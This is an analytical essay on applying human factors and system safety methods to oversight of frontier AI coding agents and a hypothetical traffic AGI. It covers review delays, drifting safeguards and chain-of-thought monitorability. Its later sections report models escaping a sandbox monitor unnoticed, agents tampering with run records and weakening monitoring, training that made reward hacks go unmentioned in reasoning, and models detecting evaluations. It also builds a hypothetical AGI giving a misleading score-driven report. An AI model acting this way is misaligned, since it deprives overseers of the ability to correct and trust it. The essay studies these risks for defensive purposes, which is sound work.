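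A similar gap affects safeguards that do have a controller. For example, an automated list determines which commands the agent may run without asking a person, but the documents don't specify who decides what goes on it. Suppose staff add two commands a month, each for a good reason. After a year the agent can run 24 more commands without asking, and the code reviewers may never have noticed the overall increase because they look at one change at a time.

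These are mostly gaps in controls on the developer, the kind that Salmon's group had specified least. Carlucci and colleagues note that the missing people may exist inside the companies, but nobody outside can verify it. A second stage of their method compares each requirement with other evidence, such as whistleblowers' accounts, and marks it as met, violated or unknown. The company could then be asked to disclose whether it meets the requirements marked unknown.

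Companies publish some of this. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. In May 2026, OpenAI also published a governance framework explaining how its practices fit Californian and European law (OpenAI, 2026). Carlucci and colleagues don't list it among their sources, so it may have filled some of the gaps.

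Their own table weakens their last STECA finding. They report that a named officer can expand the use of a model, by allowing staff to use it before a full audit, while no named counterpart can reduce it. But the table lists the same officer as able to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The documents do leave open who would withdraw a model that is already in use.

A company can stop its own work at short notice. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in August 2026, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during an internal test. Withdrawing a model that hundreds of engineers depend on would be a harder decision than pausing a training run, and Carlucci and colleagues found no named owner for that decision.

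### Stopping the agent too late

For the STPA, Carlucci and colleagues simplified the company to three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the coding agent. Together, the controllers have seven control actions, such as shutting down a copy of the agent or changing its permissions. The researchers identified 22 unsafe control actions.

The highlighted case is a shutdown that comes after the agent has produced something dangerous. This can happen without anything having broken. In one explanation, the safety team recognises the problem immediately but has to wait for approval. In another, the warning is stuck in a queue.

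A harmful change could stay in place for hours before a person sees an alert. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring that reviews a session after it ends, and OpenAI gives a delay of about 30 minutes. Some tasks last a whole day. If an agent makes a harmful change one hour into an eight-hour session, and a person sees the alert half an hour after the session ends, the change will have been in place for seven and a half hours. Cutting the review delay to five minutes would still leave it in place for more than seven hours.

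The study's safety constraint is that the company must slow the agent down, or hold back its output, until the people overseeing it can keep up. As at the motorway ramp, this is a better remedy than faster human reactions, but it also slows every harmless change. The example often overstates the danger, because these companies normally have a person review code before it enters the shared codebase, and they block some risky actions as they happen. The overseers' lag matters most for actions that don't go through either check.

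The researchers did not list any way in which any of the seven actions could stop too soon or last too long. That omission makes sense for a shutdown, which has no duration. But a restriction on the agent's permissions lasts for some time, and a manager under pressure could lift it too early.

### Safeguards that wear down

The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), comes from the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel. It is based on the observation that people never do a job exactly the same way twice. The analyst divides the work into functions, which are activities such as reviewing code, and records what each one needs and produces. The output of one function may be an input, a resource or a rule for another. The analyst then asks what would happen if several functions varied at once, each within its normal range. "Resonance" is when these variations combine into a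 large effect.

Carlucci and colleagues used six functions. In four of them, a developer gives the agent a task, the agent writes code, staff and automated checks decide whether to accept it, and a monitoring system examines the session. The other two provide the computing infrastructure and the company's policies. The researchers found four ways good safeguards could get worse without anything failing.

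The first is a slow drift in several safeguards at once. Staff weaken control through individually reasonable decisions, such as granting exceptions to the rules, switching off alerts that never catch anything, and reviewing more code in the same number of hours.

Suppose a company has three checks, each of which misses one in ten harmful changes. If they miss changes independently, 1 in 1,000 harmful changes gets past all three. If each check worsens until it misses two in ten, still independently, 8 in 1,000 get through. If the three checks also come to miss the same changes, perhaps because they all rely on the same outdated policy, 200 in 1,000 get through.

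The second pattern is sudden. The company replaces its model overnight, but staff had adjusted the monitoring to the habits of the old one.

In the third, the agent gradually writes more of the codebase, including the tests and documentation. Later versions of the agent read this material as context, and reviewers use it to judge what is normal, so a bias in the agent's early work can become part of the standard for its later work.

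In the last pattern, a reviewer reads the agent's account of a change before examining the code, and is then likely to check whether the code fits the account instead of judging the code independently. Giving the reviewer more time wouldn't solve this.

These are plausible, and they concern people as much as software, as HFE researchers have said about automation for decades. But the evidence for them is thin. FRAM needs observations of how people actually work, and the analysts had only the companies' descriptions of how people are supposed to work. The model also treats company policy as a background function, which has outputs but no inputs, so it can show that a change in policy would affect everything else, but not why policy would drift. The reasons given (productivity, tiredness with alerts, growing trust) come from the analysts' own knowledge, as MILTON's motives did.

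FRAM didn't fit the agent perfectly either. The method normally assumes that machines vary little, so the researchers had to override that assumption. It also assumes that everyone is doing their best, which excludes an agent that deliberately works against its overseers. The researchers discarded two other patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards and the other because it was ordinary software quality control. Reporting those failures makes the remaining four patterns somewhat more credible.

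The researchers conclude that all three methods produced findings that tests of the model alone would not. This is true almost by definition, since no test of a model can measure how tired its reviewers are. It is less clear whether the methods were needed, because an experienced engineering manager might have identified reviewer fatigue and outdated alerts in an afternoon. The researchers didn't make that comparison.

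Carlucci and colleagues' most useful proposal is to measure how long the company takes to act on an alert, how many of the agent's changes each reviewer handles, and how many exceptions to the rules exist and how old they are. They would publish summaries and give the full figures to an auditor in confidence, because the details could help an attacker. A company could use these figures to find out whether its safeguards are drifting.

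### Automating the analysis

Analyses like these take a long time and need specialists, which is one reason software developers rarely do them. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, proposed using a language model for part of the work. Their example was a chatbot that recommends hiking trails, which they chose because it seems harmless.

With the help of GPT-4o, the researchers identified 20 groups with an interest in the chatbot, including local businesses and the organisations that look after the trails. They listed 145 losses these groups could suffer and 1,159 hazards that could lead to those losses. Listing the hazards took GPT-4o a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. It then merged them into 50 under human supervision. The researchers say they would not otherwise have thought of the hazard that the chatbot could send people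 to ecologically sensitive areas.

They designed controls for three of the 50, including a dashboard for monitoring the chatbot. When they later looked for unsafe control actions, they realised that nobody had been assigned to watch the dashboard, so they added automatic alerts and a monthly check on the person responsible.

Some of the hazards are less impressive. "System lacks a centralized dashboard" describes a missing control rather than a dangerous state of the system, and it already assumes the solution. An STPA specialist would probably have rejected it. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that developers without safety training may do a more superficial analysis with such a tool, and they want people to keep deciding which risks matter. They didn't compare the results with a specialist's.

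Carlucci and colleagues partly automated their STPA of frontier developers. They had a language model generate about 250 scenarios and a second copy of the model sort them into about 30 types. They warn that this may have skewed which scenarios they considered.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) deals with that problem by applying STPA to an AI-assisted STPA tool. It finds hazards such as a model call that nobody logged, or a report that is emailed before anyone has resolved its errors. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes using STPA to find an agent's hazards, then tracking the flow of information so that software can block forbidden flows. For example, the software could stop medical records from reaching a public website without relying on the agent to follow that rule.

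### What developers do instead

There is little public evidence that developers use STPA, STECA or FRAM. In April 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* described the application of system safety engineering to frontier AI as still comparatively limited. It found that company safety frameworks focus on what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and are less systematic about the access people give it and the setting in which they use it. Companies may run such analyses privately. But Hong and colleagues, drawing on interview studies of people who build AI products, report that practitioners hesitate to adopt hazard analysis without more time, incentives and support from managers.

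OpenAI's documents fit this description. OpenAI arranged outside tests of GPT-5 for abilities such as working alone for long periods, deception and cyberattack. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers released models and, in some cases, internal use where a model might get round oversight. The framework draws on risk standards including ISO 42001, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* classes among the standards written mainly for narrow AI.

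The closest thing to a systems analysis in practice comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its assessments from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and the entries are named after models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) instead assessed companies, which gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI, though they approved which confidential details METR could publish.

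METR also drew on a recent embedded red-teaming exercise, in which testers work inside a company and try to get past its safeguards. Such a tester could observe how engineers review an agent's code day to day. FRAM needs this kind of evidence, and Carlucci and colleagues lacked it.

The scenario Mylius analysed came from a sketch of a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Analysts could use STPA to help decide what such an argument has to prove. For example, a safety case for the coding agent might need to show that staff can stop it before a harmful change reaches customers. FRAM gives a reason to expect the evidence to go out of date. A case that was sound in March may no longer hold in September if the company has changed the model and tripled the amount of code the agent writes.

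The same difficulty would affect audits. OpenAI has backed Californian bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. If a developer was audited once a year and replaced its internal model every two months, it would replace the model six times between audits, and each replacement could leave the monitoring out of date. An auditor would catch this only by asking for records from the months in between. The measurements that Carlucci and colleagues propose would be suitable.

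### Has human factors research had any influence?

The ten HFE researchers who gave their views on AGI in 2023 disagreed about whether anybody would listen to their field. Hancock, the most pessimistic, expected its influence to be admirable but barely noticeable. He argued that companies use human-centred methods when these help profits and drop them when they seem to threaten profits. He also thought that professional standards might put HFE's ideas into practice, but that they take years and AI would move too fast for them.

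Burns, of the University of Waterloo in Canada, also feared that HFE was already behind, but thought researchers could do something about it. She wanted them to work with AI developers, publish in computer science journals and have their students take machine learning courses. Read wanted developers and policymakers to help write the recommendations, since they would have to carry them out. Salmon thought HFE specialists should join the teams building AGI, and complained that people in AI safety didn't fully understand what HFE could do.

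Use of these methods has since spread further than Hancock's forecast would suggest. In 2023, Salmon named STPA and FRAM as ways to forecast the risks of AGI, and by 2026 researchers were applying both to frontier developers. Carlucci and colleagues presented their study at an International Conference on Machine Learning workshop, the kind of venue where Burns wanted such work to appear.

The four authors list affiliations with the University of Oxford and the risk management organisation SaferAI, or describe themselves as independent. Neither their paper nor Barrett and colleagues' paper cites anything by Salmon's group. They took STPA from Leveson and FRAM from Hollnagel. The work on MILTON and the Executor seems to have played no part, though two reference lists are a small sample and ideas can spread without a citation.

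Hancock's argument about developers' behaviour is still the stronger one. HFE researchers might welcome the new outside assessments of whole companies, but nothing in the public record shows that HFE led to them. Read's group included government, industry and technology developers in its 2024 study of Australian roads. No frontier AI company has publicly done the equivalent by opening its incident records and review figures to a team using these methods, and Carlucci and colleagues had to work from what the companies chose to publish.

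## What people and an AGI must know about each other

Engineers who supervise a coding agent need to know enough to stop it in time, but they don't need all the information the agent has. HFE researchers call this situation awareness, a term from aviation for knowing what is going on well enough to act. McLean and colleagues used one theory of it, distributed situation awareness, to consider what MILTON's controllers would have to know.

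### Awareness that belongs to a system

Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and colleagues set out the theory of distributed situation awareness in 2006. Earlier researchers had mostly studied how much of a situation one person, such as a pilot, understood, while Stanton and Salmon's group studied the whole system. They define situation awareness as the knowledge active in a system for a particular task at a particular time. As an airliner comes in to land, the air traffic controller knows where the other aircraft are, the pilots know how their own aircraft is handling, and the autopilot stores the altitude they selected. None of them has or needs all of this information.

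Under the theory, knowledge therefore needs to be compatible rather than identical, which means that it fits together well enough for everyone to do their jobs. If a burst pipe closes a road, a bus driver needs to know the diversion and a repair crew needs to know where the valve is. Giving both of them all the information would mostly make it harder for each to find the part they need.

Agents keep their knowledge compatible through transactions, which are exchanges of information. A transaction can be a sentence, a warning light or a nod. The receiver interprets it according to its own task, so two agents can learn different things from the same message. One agent can also make up for a gap in another's awareness, as when a co-pilot notices a warning that the captain has missed.

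### Can a machine be aware?

Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, rejects the idea that awareness can be spread over machines. In Endsley's model, a person perceives what is in a situation, understands what it means and projects what will happen next. Only a mind can do this. A radar screen may show an approaching aircraft, but nobody is aware of the aircraft until someone looks at the screen and understands it. Stanton and Salmon's group reply that they are explaining how a system performs, not claiming that instruments have experiences. If the pilots rely on the autopilot to hold an altitude, an analyst who leaves out the autopilot can't explain how the aircraft stays at that altitude.

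Most of the MILTON analysis holds whichever side is right, because an analyst who breaks a link only needs to assume that MILTON has information its controllers lack. The exception is an item called "AGI awareness", which the researchers listed separately from MILTON's data, plans and reasons. If awareness means the information active in a task, engineers could look for it by testing which inputs change MILTON's decisions. If it means conscious understanding, nobody knows how to detect it in a machine or report it to a control room.

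Endsley's objection applies more strongly to the people than to the AGI. MILTON could display its entire plan on a screen, and the system would then contain the knowledge, but the controllers might still not understand it.

### Explainable situation awareness

McLean and colleagues propose that controllers should have "explainable SA" (situation awareness). The conventional part of the proposal is that MILTON and its controllers should have compatible knowledge of the roads, including safety, congestion, emissions and cost. The new part is that the controllers should also be aware of what MILTON is aware of, with access to its "mind". McLean and colleagues call this a critical design requirement for AGI systems.

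The proposal came from the broken-links analysis, in which the analysts identified five messages from MILTON to its controllers that matter for keeping it under control. Their descriptions of what goes wrong without each message also suggest how the controllers would use it.

| MILTON shows its controllers | The controllers use it to |
|---|---|
| Its behaviour | Check that it keeps to its rules and to ethical standards |
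| Its plans | Compare them with the plans its designers programmed |
| The options it simulates | See whether they fit its goals, rules and ethics |
| Its reasons | Decide whether to trust a decision, including a radical one |
| Its awareness | Learn what it understands and how it reasons and learns |

This list is more useful to a designer than a general call for transparency, but it leaves open how much detail the controllers should see, which could be a very large amount. In the study's information network, 26 of the other 40 kinds of information are linked to MILTON's plans. A controller who wanted to judge one plan thoroughly might have to consult all 26 while MILTON was already working on the next.

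The theory implies that the controllers should get only the information their task requires, so someone has to write a summary, and MILTON is the obvious candidate. Gemma Read, one of the ten HFE researchers who gave their views on AGI in 2023, expected a superintelligent AGI to design its own interfaces with people. People would then see what the AGI was thinking through an interface it had designed.

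Even an honest summary might not help, because MILTON's true reason for a decision could be one that no controller can follow. McLean and colleagues suggest that MILTON could simplify its workload by merging tasks into combinations that make no sense to the people working with it, and that a superior intelligence may see connections between pieces of information that human analysts can't.

### Two messages about a flooded underpass

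Suppose a traffic AGI manages a district with an underpass that floods. At 4.00 pm it plans to close the underpass at 4.10, and it tells the ambulance dispatcher that the route over the bridge takes three minutes longer. The dispatcher replies that an ambulance with a patient on board will reach the underpass at 4.12. The water is still shallow enough to drive through, so the AGI moves the closure to 4.15.

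The dispatcher and the AGI each learn enough about the other's plans from the exchange to do their own jobs. This keeps their knowledge compatible, even though the dispatcher never learns how deep the water is and the AGI never learns what is wrong with the patient.

The AGI then reports to its controllers that the water is 20 cm deep and rising. It also reports that it closed the underpass at 4.15 because of the risk of flooding, after simulating two alternatives that would have caused longer delays. A controller checks the depth against a separate gauge, which also shows 20 cm.

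This report has an entry for almost everything in the table, and its figures are right, but it is misleading. The road authority scores the AGI on delays on the authority's own roads. The bridge belongs to a neighbouring council, so closing the underpass moves the queue to a road where delays don't affect the score. The AGI would therefore have closed the underpass even if there had been only a puddle in it. The controllers now think the AGI is cautious, and everything on their screens fits that belief.

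The AGI may have given the usual explanation for a closure without meaning to deceive anyone, because it had no accurate record of what drove its decision. Either way, the controllers could find out by running the same afternoon in a simulator with delays on the bridge included in the score. If the AGI then left the underpass open, flooding wasn't the reason for the closure. But somebody would have to suspect the scoring rule before thinking of that test.

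### What current models write down

The nearest thing to explainable SA in current AI is the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts. A reader can often find plans, options and reasons in it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers monitor this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. It also warns that the ability to do so may be fragile, and asks developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

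A model's written chain of thought can differ from the process that produced its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) tested this by asking models the same comparison in both directions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. A model that argues for "yes" both times probably chose its answer before finding an argument for it. The rate of these contradictions was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 7% for Claude Haiku 3.5, but only 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 when it reasoned at length. Those models are old now, and the test detects only explanations that contradict each other, so it would not have flagged the underpass report.

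More recent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al.) drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight was likely to erode. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) had reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected.

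One of AISI's tests measured how well models could solve mathematics problems without writing down any steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models tested before it could only solve problems that would take such a student up to about six minutes. If an AGI could plan this much without writing anything down, it could compare several ways of running the evening rush hour before it started writing its explanation.

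Constantin reported in September 2026 that outside safety researchers believed Astra reasons less in visible text (*Astra appears to think without showing its work*). In a 2025 paper, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-authors had asked developers to report such changes.

AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, although they still struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. The models were following an instruction, so the test doesn't show how often they would leave content out unprompted.

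The trend varies by company. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported a reassuring result. But Cheng (2026) pointed out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its chain of thought than any model current that autumn, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark didn't exist yet. A developer could have relied on the model's written reasoning without knowing how easily the model could shape it.

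### Watching only what a model does

Controllers who can't rely on what an AGI writes can still monitor its actions. AISI also tested this, by telling models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what a model can reach, while an automated monitor examined the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it actually made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models and 32% for an unnamed newer model.

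The 45% leaves out the runs in which Mythos refused to try. Of every 100 runs, it refused 64, attempted 36 and got out unnoticed in about 16. Mythos was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The test shows what an action log can miss when a model follows an instruction to escape, but it doesn't measure how often a model would try by itself. Since the monitor never saw the model's reasoning, the test also can't show how many of the 16 escapes would have been caught by reading it.

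Written reasoning still exposes some misconduct. OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to tamper with records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of work inside the company. The reasoning remained transparent in those cases, and METR found no evidence that an agent had successfully altered it. But reading the reasoning helps least when nothing else looks odd. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. The underpass closure is such a case, because a road closed in the rain looks normal.

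### Why the window is closing

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traced the change to particular stages of building a model. As stand-ins for monitorability, researchers led by Jeffrey Wang studied the same two abilities that AISI had tested: solving problems without written reasoning, and controlling what the reasoning contains.

The first improves as perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from huge amounts of writing:

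perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next. If p is always 1/10, the perplexity is 10, as though the model were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. If p is always 1/8, the perplexity falls to 8. Developers want lower perplexity because models that predict better are generally more capable. Some changes to a model's architecture also increase what it can do without writing it out.

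The second ability can grow with reinforcement learning and with training on text from other models. OpenAI concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

The two stand-ins are imperfect, as OpenAI acknowledges, because a model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning. But the finding about perplexity is a problem for anyone designing MILTON, because developers can make a model opaque without intending to. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents further evidence of a strong correlation between the two and asks every frontier developer to publish its own figures. With those figures, a road authority could at least judge how much unwritten planning to expect from a model before buying it.

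### Training that taught silence

Rewarding good reports and penalising bad ones may not fix the problem for an authority. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case in which something similar went wrong. In a small training run, separate from any released model, the model's written reasoning affected its reward. Google used the run to estimate the effects of this kind of training, and looked at reward hacking, which means getting a good score by an unwanted shortcut.

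Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention at all rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model began with 100 hacks, and that the 26% rise applies to their number. About 11 of the first 100 would have been silent and 89 open, compared with about 46 silent and 80 open among the final 126. The open hacks barely declined, while the silent ones roughly quadrupled. A supervisor who judged the model by how often it mentioned shortcuts would have reported a large improvement.

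The researchers also looked at a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that pressure on the text caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the other run. But this was one small run, and the size of the effect could be quite different in a large model.

MILTON's training should therefore be kept separate from its reports to the controllers. McLean and colleagues worry that MILTON might hide poor results to avoid punishment, such as a loss of functions or autonomy. The Google run suggests that concealment doesn't require a plan. If alarming explanations lower the score, training can remove the explanations without removing the behaviour.

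Other kinds of training may make reasoning more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a model when its reasoning helps to predict its output. It uses mutual information, which measures how much uncertainty about one thing disappears when you learn another:

information in the reasoning = uncertainty about the output before reading it − uncertainty after reading it

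If a model's answer is "yes" half the time and "no" the other half, a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty about each answer. If the model's reasoning lets the reader predict each answer with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reasoning provided about 0.53 bits of information.

The researchers tried this on three models that had been deliberately trained to make their reasoning less monitorable, and monitorability improved in all three. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models without that training. These results weigh against OpenAI's forecast. Because the method doesn't use a monitor during training, it avoids teaching the model to satisfy one.

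However, an AGI's written reasoning can predict an action perfectly and still give the wrong reason for it. Suppose the traffic AGI writes "flood risk, so close the underpass" whenever it closes the underpass and at no other time, but actually closes it for a different reason. It would earn the full reward because controllers could predict every closure from its reasoning, even though they would be wrong about why the underpass was closing.

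### Telling a true report from a false one

Distributed situation awareness works well for identifying what people need to know when their task is clear. The dispatcher, for example, needed a closing time and a detour. MILTON's controllers have the vaguer task of noticing if the AGI starts to go wrong, and what they need to know depends on how it might go wrong. At the underpass, the crucial fact was that delays on the bridge didn't count. That fact came from the people who wrote the scoring rule, and it isn't among the five things MILTON is supposed to show. Designers using the theory work out what each agent needs to know for its task, but for this task they also need a separate account of how AGIs fail.

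The theory has no test for whether a report is true. Compatibility means that agents' knowledge fits together, and a well-made false report can fit too. The closest thing to a check is the principle that one agent can make up for gaps in another's awareness, which works for facts that several agents can observe. The gauge reading could have exposed a lie about the depth of the water, and police or hospital records could expose false crash figures. But only the AGI knows its reasons, its plans and the options it rejected, so no other agent can correct what it reports about them.

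To check explanations of a model's behavior, controllers would have to borrow methods from AI research. They could ask the model a question in both directions, change the scoring rule in a simulator, or compare two training runs that differ in one respect. Each method tests an explanation against what the model does under different conditions, without relying on the model's own account.

Such tests work best when the model can't recognise them. This conflicts with the spirit of distributed situation awareness, in which an AGI should know a good deal about what its controllers are doing. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of the runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 Argon wrote that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching.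 MILTON's designers would therefore have to decide which facts about its controllers to keep from it, such as which of the afternoon's floods are simulated.

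## Do different analysts find the same risks?

The findings on MILTON, the Executor and the generic AI company each came from a single team. If a second team used the same method and produced a very different list of risks, a road authority wouldn't know which list to act on. HFE researchers call a method reliable if different analysts get the same results with it, and the same analyst gets the same results again later. They call it valid if the risks it identifies are the real ones. Since nobody has a complete list of the real risks, they usually compare an analyst's list with one written by experts.

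A method can be reliable without being valid. For example, two analysts who learned from the same teacher may produce identical lists of risks that omit the same danger.

### Scoring a list of risks

Suppose an airport plans to run driverless shuttle buses. Two analysts, Ana and Ben, consider the same 100 possible risks, and 20 of these later prove real over years of operation. Each analyst flags 15 risks, of which 10 are real. Seven risks appear on both lists, and six of those are real.

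A hit is a real risk that the analyst flagged, and a miss is a real risk that the analyst didn't flag. A false alarm is a flagged risk that isn't real, and a correct rejection is a risk that isn't real and that the analyst didn't flag. To score reliability, researchers use Ben's list in place of the real risks, so a hit is any risk that both analysts flagged.

| Comparison | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Correlation |
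|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana or Ben against the real risks | 10 | 10 | 5 | 75 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| Ana against Ben | 7 | 8 | 8 | 77 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Both lists combined, against the real risks | 14 | 6 | 9 | 71 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.56 |

The last three columns use these formulas, in which H, M, FA and CR are the four counts:

hit rate = H / (H + M)

false alarm rate = FA / (FA + CR)

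Matthews correlation = (H × CR − FA × M) / √((H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M))

The correlation is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for guesswork. Ana's is (10 × 75 − 5 × 10) / √(15 × 20 × 80 × 85) = 700/1,428 = 0.49. Ben is equally accurate, but each analyst flagged fewer than half of the risks the other flagged.

Correct rejections can make these scores look better than they should. If somebody added 900 absurd risks that no analyst would flag, Ana's false alarm rate would fall from 0.06 to 0.005 and the correlation would rise to 0.57, without any change to Ana's list.

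### What the tests found

Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, tested STPA, EAST-BL and the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System (Net-HARMS). An analyst using Net-HARMS looks for risks in the tasks in a work system, then for new risks that arise when those risks interact. Participants applied the methods on two occasions. The researchers compared each person's results with their own earlier results and with a standard analysis.

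All three methods had weak to moderate reliability and validity. Analysts found the most risks with STPA, but the differences between the methods' scores weren't statistically significant. Hulme and colleagues concluded that the methods deserve continued use once researchers have extended them to improve their scores. That conclusion is generous for anyone who has to rely on a single analysis today. The study didn't measure whether analysts agreed with one another, which is probably harder than matching their own earlier results.

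Evidence on whether analysts agree comes from *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), a sister study of methods for explaining past accidents. Thirty safety and HFE practitioners analysed a 2018 Arizona crash, in which an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and repeated their analysis four weeks later. They used three methods: AcciMap, which arranges an accident's causes by level, from government down to equipment, and links them; STAMP-CAST, the version of STAMP for accidents; and AcciNet, which starts from a network of tasks. For each method, the participants had training, half an hour of practice on the Herald of Free Enterprise disaster, and an hour to work alone under exam conditions.

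The researchers compared each of the 30 with their own earlier work, and compared ten of the more experienced ones with each other.

| Method | Hit rate, same analyst | Hit rate, different analysts | Correlation, same analyst | Correlation, different analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| STAMP-CAST | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| AcciNet | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.34 |

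The researchers wanted hit rates above 0.8, but no method came close. With STAMP-CAST, different analysts agreed with each other about as well as one analyst agreed with their own earlier attempt. This may be partly because the ten analysts were more experienced and the researchers compared their second attempts, which followed extra training.

These scores come from an easy version of the task. The researchers gave participants the causes of the crash, a finished control structure for STAMP-CAST and a finished task network for AcciNet. They say the scores would have been lower if participants had built those models themselves. The MILTON team had to build its networks and invent the system they described.

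Drawing links was the least reliable step. AcciMap users put causes on the same level as before 76% of the time, but their hit rate for links between causes was 0.36 against their own earlier work and 0.27 against other people's. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* also describes a healthcare study in which three teams used AcciMap to analyse the same case and drew 15, 31 and 21 links. EAST links represent something different from AcciMap links, but MILTON's centrality scores and list of risks depend on which links the team drew.

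The participants were mostly new to the methods, so specialists like the MILTON team might do better. The researchers suggest that teams might also be more consistent than individuals, but they didn't test either possibility. Validity was no better in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, by Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, where practitioners' analyses using the same three accident methods correlated only weakly to moderately with expert analyses. None of these tests covered WDA-BN, the method behind the Executor's main finding.

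STPA has a similar weak point in its control structure. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) notes that analysts with different perspectives draw this structure differently, and that every later step depends on it. The paper offers fixed modelling steps for self-adaptive software and a minimum set of unsafe actions and causes to consider. This should make results more repeatable, but the researchers didn't test this with several analysts.

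Automation doesn't remove the variation. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* compared language models from five vendors running standard STPA on hardware systems and found that their thoroughness varied more than threefold. When the paper's tool analysed itself, all 156 unsafe control actions had a linked hazard and a safety constraint. The software creates those entries automatically, so their presence is no evidence that the hazards are the right ones.

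### STPA against older methods

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with FMEA and fault trees. Twenty-one students were divided into three groups, and each group used all three techniques, each on a different system (train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system). The groups had two hours of training and up to two hours of work per technique, then agreed on a list of software safety requirements.

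| Technique | "Recall" | Types of requirement covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.443 | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 0.231 | 30% | 88 minutes |

Recall normally means the share of the true answers found. Here the three figures add up to exactly 1, which suggests that the researchers divided each technique's count by the combined length of all three lists. If so, a longer list scores higher whether or not its entries matter. STPA scored 36% higher than FMEA but took 23% longer, so its advantage per hour was only about 11%. The coverage figures are better evidence, because listing the same type of requirement twice doesn't raise them, but the comparison still depends on only nine lists from inexperienced analysts.

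*A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* mentions two comparisons for autonomous ships in which researchers judged STPA the best at covering the most important hazards. In a study of mobile robots, researchers found STPA better than bowtie analysis, which diagrams the causes and consequences of one dangerous event, but recommended using both. These studies don't show that the extra hazards STPA finds are real. The fertiliser plant comparison that Leveson favours is better evidence on that point.

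### The methods' developers disagree about the standard

The field has known about these problems since at least 1999, when Stanton and a colleague challenged HFE researchers to prove that their methods worked. Two decades later, *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics* (Salmon, Read and colleagues, 2020) found that researchers had done little to meet this challenge for systems methods. Its seven authors each answered the same questions about reliability and validity, prediction, and whether practitioners use the methods.

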